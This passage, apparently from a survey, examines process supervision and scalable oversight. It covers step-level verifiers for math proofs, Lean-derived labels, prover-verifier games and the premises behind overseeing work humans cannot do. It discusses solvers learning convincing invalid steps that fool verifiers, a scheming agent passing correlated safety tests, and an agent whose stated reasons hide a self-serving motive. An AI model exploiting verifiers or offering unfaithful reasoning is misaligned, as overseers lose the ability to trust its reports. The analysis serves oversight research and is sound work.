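Continuation labels worked best for finding errors on grade-school problems and worst on olympiad problems, where the scorer also rejected nearly half of the sound solutions. A completer that cannot finish hard problems would produce this pattern, but that can't be the whole explanation. A scorer trained on the public Math-Shepherd labels had the opposite problem on the olympiad set, accepting 95% of the sound solutions but finding only 4% of the errors.

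The continuations and the model judge agreed on about 40% of the solutions. A scorer trained on only those solutions found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

**Critiques written with a reference in view.** In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a verifier to write a critique before giving its verdict. To get training examples, they had a model critique solutions while looking at a reference solution that reached the correct answer, then kept only the critiques whose verdict was right. Filtering alone was not enough, because a model that guesses gets half of its yes-or-no verdicts right, so poor critiques would pass the filter. They never gave the trained verifier a reference solution.

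The verifier's critiques look like step-by-step checking but contain a lot of re-solving. In one problem, two streaming services cost $10 each with a 20% discount for taking both, and the solver priced the pair at $8. The verifier wrote its own "Expected Answer" for that step, $16, and rejected the step because the solver's price didn't match. Redoing one small step is much easier than redoing the whole problem, but a verifier that works this way must still be able to carry out each step.

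Continuations and reference-guided critiques both require a known answer, so developers can't use either to label a solution to an open problem. Continuations also fail when the completer can't reach the known answer. Newer work still depends on known answers. *StepWiser* (2025) trains a judge on step labels derived from verified final answers. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) has a logic program check each inference, but a successful solution must also match the reference answer.

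The trained verifier may still be useful on problems harder than those it learned from. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained theirs on grade-school problems and had it choose among solutions to competition problems. The share solved rose from 28% to 44.6%. If this generalization extends far enough, labels from solved problems could help oversee unsolved ones. But the researchers measured it on problems with known answers, and an overseer would have to rely on it where it cannot be measured.

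### Training proof verifiers without an answer key

A proof has no final answer to match, so training a verifier for proofs needs another source of labels. Shao, Luo and colleagues had mathematical experts grade proofs of contest problems as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). Their verifier reads the problem, the proof and a grading guide, lists any issues and gives a score. If the expert's score is *s* and the verifier's is *s*′, the reward is

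*R* = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

A verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score but citing a flaw that doesn't exist. To prevent this, the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported issues exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of scoring accuracy. The same meta-verifier supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so the true gain may be smaller.

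In the last two rounds of training, models replaced the human graders entirely:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof several times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a problem, several times over, and a majority decides whether the problem is real.
3. If enough confirmed analyses give the proof its lowest score, it receives that score. If no analysis finds a real problem, it receives a 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

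Running the verifier many times works well for flaws that it finds some of the time. If it has a 20% chance of finding a flaw and its attempts are independent, 64 attempts will all miss the flaw less than once in a million times. But more attempts don't help with a flaw that the verifier never finds. The procedure then labels the proof as perfect, and the next version of the verifier learns to accept such proofs. The meta-verifier can't catch the flaw either, because it reviews only the problems that the verifier reports.

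The solver trained against this verifier scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. It revised its proofs until one passed all 64 checks or it ran out of rounds, and experts then graded the results. This is good evidence that a verifier's verdicts can improve a solver without an answer key. However, human experts knew or could recognise solutions to all the problems, and the verifier scored whole proofs instead of labelling individual steps.

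*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets its labels from agreement among several language models, and people audit the results. Models often make the same errors, so the quality of these labels depends heavily on the audit.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses a proof checker instead. A model writes a proof in numbered sentences and pairs each sentence with a formal step in Lean. It gets no feedback from Lean while writing, so its mistakes are genuine failed attempts. Lean then checks the formal steps in order. Sentences before the first failed step get the label "correct", and the sentence paired with that step and all later ones get "incorrect". Another model tries to separate mathematical errors from faulty Lean code and, when the whole proof passes, confirms that the sentences match the formal steps. This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled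 steps, without anyone supplying an answer or a reference proof.

The team used these labels to train a small verifier that reads only ordinary language, and compared it with the same model trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels. Each benchmark has its own accuracy score out of 100, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark | Before training | Human labels | Lean labels | Best of four commercial models |
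|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 80.3 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 86.0 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 85.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 48.6 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 84.9 |

The first row is the least informative, because the labels in that benchmark come from the same procedure as the training data. Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are better tests because they contain difficult proofs graded by other people's standards. On both, training on the Lean labels scored more than nine points higher than training on the human labels. The human labels did better on ProcessBench, which consists of solutions with short final answers, the same type the human labels cover. Grading in ProcessBench is also more lenient about true steps that lack a justification.

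The Lean labels are noisy. In a blind audit, Claude Opus 5 disputed only one of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. In response, the team removed every proof whose first failure looked like a problem with the Lean code. Even in the two largest remaining error classes, Claude had judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. Most of these steps were probably correct in prose but had a faulty Lean version.

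Lean can label a proof of a theorem that no overseer could prove, which neither continuations nor reference-guided critiques can do. But the theorem needs a formal statement, and the solver must be able to write its argument in Lean as well as in English. Few tasks outside mathematics meet these conditions.

### The argument for scalable oversight

The case for using process supervision on work that the overseer could not do depends on five premises:

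1. The work divides into written steps.
2. The overseer can judge a step that it could not have found.
3. Its judgements are accurate enough to train on.
4. Training on them does not produce steps that merely look right.
5. The written steps are the ones that matter.

Mathematics satisfies the first premise almost by definition. Ought's example, a review of the evidence on iron supplements, fits it less well. The reviewer clarifies the question, searches for studies, checks whether each is a randomised trial, discards those with too much risk of bias and combines the rest. Anyone can check whether a study was randomised, but deciding how much bias is too much, or how to combine studies that disagree, takes the kind of judgement that dividing the task into steps was supposed to make unnecessary.

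Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that research on AI safety is full of such judgements. They are concerned about a plan to have AI agents do much of the research needed to decide whether the next generation of agents is safe. They call a task *fuzzy* if it lacks clear criteria for success, and *hard to supervise* if human judgement of the result is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned test model is to a real system. Dividing up the task still helps if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question whether they are.

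Even when every piece is right, the overseer can combine them wrongly. Suppose ten papers each report that a new agent is not *scheming*, meaning that it isn't secretly pursuing its own goal. Suppose also that the agent had a 50% chance of scheming before the tests, that a harmless agent would always pass, and that a scheming one would pass each paper's test half the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that the agent is scheming falls to 0.1%. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, and a scheming agent would pass every test if it is false, the chance is about 17%. A verifier that checked each paper separately could approve all ten without checking the shared assumption. Bowkis and colleagues think that existing oversight methods, including debate, lack a satisfactory way to combine this kind of evidence.

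### Judging steps one could not have found

The chessboard proof shows that the second premise holds for some steps. In a less clear-cut example, Lightman and colleagues' process reward model regularly picked out correct solutions to problems the solver got right only a few percent of the time. Majority voting would usually have missed these solutions.

An expert may also be able to reject an answer without knowing the right one. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, give the example of a cardiologist who can say that a patient's illness is not a heart disease but cannot identify it. In their method, each question has *K* possible answers, and a specialist is responsible for each. The overseer picks a specialist at random and asks whether that specialist's option is right. If *q* is the share of rejected options that the AI system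 also avoided, its accuracy is approximately

(*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

With four options and *q* = 90%, the estimated accuracy is 70%. Reaching the same precision takes almost four times as many rejections as ordinary labels. The method can evaluate a system on questions that no single specialist could answer, provided the specialists' rejections are reliable. But it estimates accuracy over many questions and does not judge the reasoning behind any answer.

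Training can also make a solver's steps easier to judge. In a *prover-verifier game*, a prover learns to write solutions that a weaker verifier can check, while the verifier learns to reject convincing solutions with wrong answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this on grade-school mathematics and found a tension between accuracy and ease of checking. A prover trained in the game reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They called this difference the *legibility tax*.

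*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids the legibility tax by using one model to solve the problem and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer. The solver was 57.0% accurate on its own and 56.9% after translation, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original game. The models were small and old, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

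The training also depends on an answer key, because the translator loses reward when it makes a wrong answer from the solver look more convincing than usual. Without a key, a translator rewarded for convincing the verifier would learn to defend wrong answers as well as right ones. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that later work would need few or no known answers.

### Labels accurate enough to train on

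Training doesn't require perfect labels. Lightman and colleagues accepted labellers who agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of test questions. The Lean labels improved verifiers even though many of the "incorrect" labels were probably wrong.

Labelling mistakes do more harm when they are systematic than when they are random. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong. If the mistakes are random, about four out of five labels for every type of step are still right, and a model trained on enough of them can learn the correct rule. If the mistakes all concern one fallacy that labellers never recognise, every label for that fallacy is wrong, and more labels only make the model more confident in accepting it. Comparing labels from different labellers also reveals random mistakes, but not a fallacy they all miss.

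Shared blind spots seem most likely on problems beyond the overseer's ability. Bowkis and colleagues note that whole scientific fields have held on to wrong ideas for decades, as physicists did with the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves. Experiments eventually corrected those ideas, but an overseer who wrongly concludes that an AI system is safe may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

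### Steps that only look right

A verifier that performs well on ordinary solutions may perform much worse on solutions from a model trained to pass its checks. Suppose it accepts 95% of valid steps and rejects every invalid step except one convincing type, which it always accepts. On easy problems, the solver proposes a valid step half the time and a convincing invalid one 5% of the time, so about 10% of the accepted steps are invalid. On hard problems, the solver finds a valid step only 1% of the time but still produces a convincing invalid one 5% of the time. The verifier hasn't changed, but 84% of the steps it accepts are invalid. Training on accepted steps would then mostly teach the solver to write convincing invalid ones.

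Bowkis and colleagues expect this kind of selection in AI-written research. The more strongly training rewards human approval, the more the remaining errors will be ones that reviewers don't catch. They also expect some mistakes to be unlike human ones. For example, an AI researcher might put a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

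Uesato and colleagues obtained more encouraging results on grade-school problems. After they trained a solver against their process reward model, labellers found a wrong step in 3.8% of its solutions that reached the right answer. The rate was 3.5% when the reward model only chose among solutions from a solver that hadn't trained against it, so the training didn't noticeably increase hidden errors. However, the problems were simple and the labellers had reference solutions, which gave the solver little opportunity to mislead them.

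A system rewarded for users' overall satisfaction can gain by changing what satisfies them. Uesato and colleagues argue that process supervision removes this incentive when the reward for each action depends only on a judgement of that action, because the system then gains nothing from effects on later ratings. The system could still write a step that persuades the judge when that step is assessed.

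An overseer can test for this by having experts grade a sample of steps before and after training, without showing them the verifier's scores. If the verifier's approval rate rises and the experts' does not, the solver has learned to exploit the verifier. The experts must be able to judge the sampled steps, so the test works best on problems somewhat easier than the ones that concern the overseer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying oversight in general in a similar way, using tasks that are easy for specialists to judge but hard for other people.

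### Whether the written steps are the real ones

An overseer who only wants to know whether a theorem is true does not need the fifth premise, because a valid proof establishes its conclusion no matter how the solver found it. The premise is essential when the overseer wants to know why a system acted as it did.

Suppose an AI agent chooses a safety test for its successor and gives five reasons. Each reason may be accurate, and together they may support the choice, even if the agent actually chose the test because its successor would pass. Checking the reasons one by one would not reveal this. Uesato and colleagues warn that written reasoning need not match the computation inside the model, and that this mismatch matters most where a model might deceive.

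This limits one of the benefits that OpenAI claimed for process supervision in 2023, that it directly trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. Such training applies to the written reasoning and may or may not change how the model reaches its decisions. Lightman and colleagues' experiments could not test this because they did not train the solver.

Making reasoning easier to check can make it a less accurate account of how the model reached its answer. Kim and Lee call their translator "faithful" when its answer matches the solver's, which it did 99.8% of the time on test problems. Its reward doesn't require the rewritten steps to follow the solver's own, so the translation may be a good argument for the answer but contain little information about how the solver found it.

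An overseer in this position can still evaluate the decision itself. If the five reasons show that the safety test is good, the agent's motive matters less for this choice, but it still matters for predicting what the agent will do when its successor would fail the best test.
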